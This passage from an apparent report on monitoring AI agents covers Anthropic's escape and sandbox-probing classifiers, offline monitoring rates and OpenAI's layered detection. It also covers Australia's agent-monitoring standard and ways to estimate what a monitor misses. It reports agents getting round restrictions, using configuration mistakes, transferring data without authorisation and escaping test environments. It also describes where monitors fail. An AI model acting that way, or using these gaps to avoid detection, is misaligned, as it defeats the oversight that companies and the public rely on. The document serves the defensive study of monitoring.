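Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but usually it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

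Anthropic's post doesn't report how many alarms this classifier raised, how many were real, or how many attempts it missed. It does report that automated monitors reviewed transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own test environments to reach outside resources. The monitors did find configuration mistakes that models had made use of, but the post doesn't report how many.

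Anthropic's February 2026 risk report already lists automatic offline monitoring of the company's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. An offline monitor reads records after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the first harmful action. In August, Anthropic expanded this monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports two rates from offline monitoring. The monitors found that Claude circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model replies), or fewer than 100 per million, and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%, or fewer than two per million.

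The share of runs affected could be higher, up to 0.5% for circumvention if a typical run had 50 completions. The true rates would also be higher than reported if the monitors missed cases.

Tests of the monitoring system can help answer that question, depending on what they cover. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), issued three days after publication, clarified that red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system, had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

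Human reviewers also sometimes misjudge alarms. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find training environments in which a model could cheat, and in some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives. As a result, the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. If reviewers of agents' runs make the same mistake, a company will underestimate its monitor's precision.

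### OpenAI's layers of review

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's internal traffic, with four automated layers followed by a human response:

- activation probes, which read signals from inside the model
- a model-based reviewer
- an investigative agent
- an automated investigation

Monitoring is meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse. A company that rents its model could not copy the first layer. The model-based reviewer is an LLM judge.

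Layers like these can greatly reduce false alarms, but they can also miss real problems. Suppose each of three layers checks only what the previous one flagged, and flags 90% of real problems and 5% of harmless runs. If their errors are independent, the three together catch 0.9³ = 73% of problems and raise false alarms on 0.05³ = 0.0125% of harmless runs. In practice, layers built on similar models will tend to make the same mistakes, so all three would flag more of the real problems but also more harmless runs.

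OpenAI has also used reasoning models to look for failures in real conversations with its users. According to its alignment blog, these models infer from users' reactions that the deployed model has done something wrong, even when the users have not noticed it themselves. This method uses more of the conversation than a satisfaction score does and can find problems nobody expected, but it depends on the user reacting. In the feedback run, the user gets the summary they asked for and has no reason to be unhappy, while the customers whose data leaked are not part of the conversation.

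### Statistical alarms in use

These accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI describe LLM judges, classifiers, activation probes and searches for particular kinds of text. None reports measured results for an EWMA, CUSUM or Mahalanobis alarm. For real-time monitoring, Anthropic advises outside evaluators to use a "model- or rule-based monitor" that has information about what the agent may and may not do. Shukla's production log could have provided evidence about a statistical monitor, but the paper reports no detection results for that log.

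The speed and false-alarm figures for statistical alarms on agents come from simulations and experiments. Companies may use these alarms in deployment, since latency and cost are easy to chart, but they have little reason to publish how often the alarms go off.

The preference for judges also makes sense for the incidents described here, because an unauthorised login or a false tip can consist of ordinary tool calls that are wrong because of their content and context. Loops, bursts of errors and jumps in cost, which suit statistical monitors, are less likely to be reported publicly, so published incidents are a biased sample of what goes wrong with agents.

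### What the Australian government requires

The Australian Government has added a section on agents to its technical standard for AI. Criterion AGT.8.1 requires government agencies to continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. Goal drift is one of 13 things that this monitoring "may include", so the standard suggests monitoring for it but does not require it.

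The list also includes the sequence of an agent's actions, its error messages, and whether it stays within its permissions. The standard's example is an agent that is not allowed to delete emails or audit logs. The standard also suggests alerts for high processor use, token use or latency, which are the closest thing in it to a statistical monitor. A second criterion, AGT.8.2, recommends a "control tower", a central system for overseeing all of an agency's agents.

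Neither criterion specifies how quickly or accurately a monitor must detect problems. The word "continuously" requires ongoing monitoring but sets no time limit for detection. An agency could meet AGT.8.1 with a monitor that takes a month to detect drift, or one that raises so many false alarms that staff ignore it. A testable requirement would set a maximum detection delay, a minimum detection rate for staged faults, and a maximum false-alarm rate per run. Suitable limits would differ between an agent that drafts letters and one that makes payments, which may be why the standard leaves them out.

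### Estimating what a monitor missed

Even complete alarm counts would not give a monitor's detection rate. Suppose a company's agents do 100,000 runs, the monitor flags 500 of them, and staff confirm that 40 of the flagged runs leaked data. The precision is 40/500 = 8%. The detection rate is

40 / (40 + missed leaks)

and the company does not know the number of missed leaks. If there were none, the monitor caught everything. If there were 360, it caught 10%. The alarm records would look exactly the same.

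To estimate the monitor's detection rate, someone has to check a random sample of the 99,500 runs without an alarm. If two of 1,000 sampled runs contain a leak, the best estimate is that 0.2% of all unflagged runs do, which is 199 runs. With the 40 leaks the monitor caught, that makes 239 in total, so the estimated detection rate is 40/239, or about 17%.

This estimate is very rough because the sample contained only two leaks. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 5% to 62%. Even if the sample had contained no leaks, there could still be about 300 among the unflagged runs, which would put the detection rate at only 12%. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 80% of leaks, staff would have to check about 24,000 unflagged runs and find no leaks.

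Staff can review fewer runs for the same precision if they sample more heavily where leaks are likely. Suppose only 5,000 of the unflagged runs used a tool that can send data outside the company. If staff take all 1,000 samples from this group and find two leaks, the estimate is ten missed leaks and a detection rate of 80%, with a range of roughly 53% to 95%. This only works if the company is right about which tools can leak data, because the sample would exclude an agent that found another route.

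The people or programs checking the sample also have to be better than the monitor. If an LLM judge misses a certain kind of leak, a second check by the same judge will probably miss it again, and the monitor will seem more reliable than it is. Similarly, a company can calculate detection times only for the problems it eventually finds. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, so its earlier figures could not have included that seven-month delay.

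Random sampling is nearly useless for extremely rare events. In Anthropic's wider search, the first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts. If reviewers checked 3,000 of these at random and found no incidents, they could conclude only that fewer than about 0.1% contained one, so as many as 472,000 transcripts could still contain incidents.

When real incidents are rare, a company can stage some and count how many its monitor catches. If the monitor catches 90 of 100, its detection rate for that kind of incident is probably between 82% and 95%. Like injected faults, staged incidents may look different from real ones. OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks for its own system, along with audits of current internal traffic.
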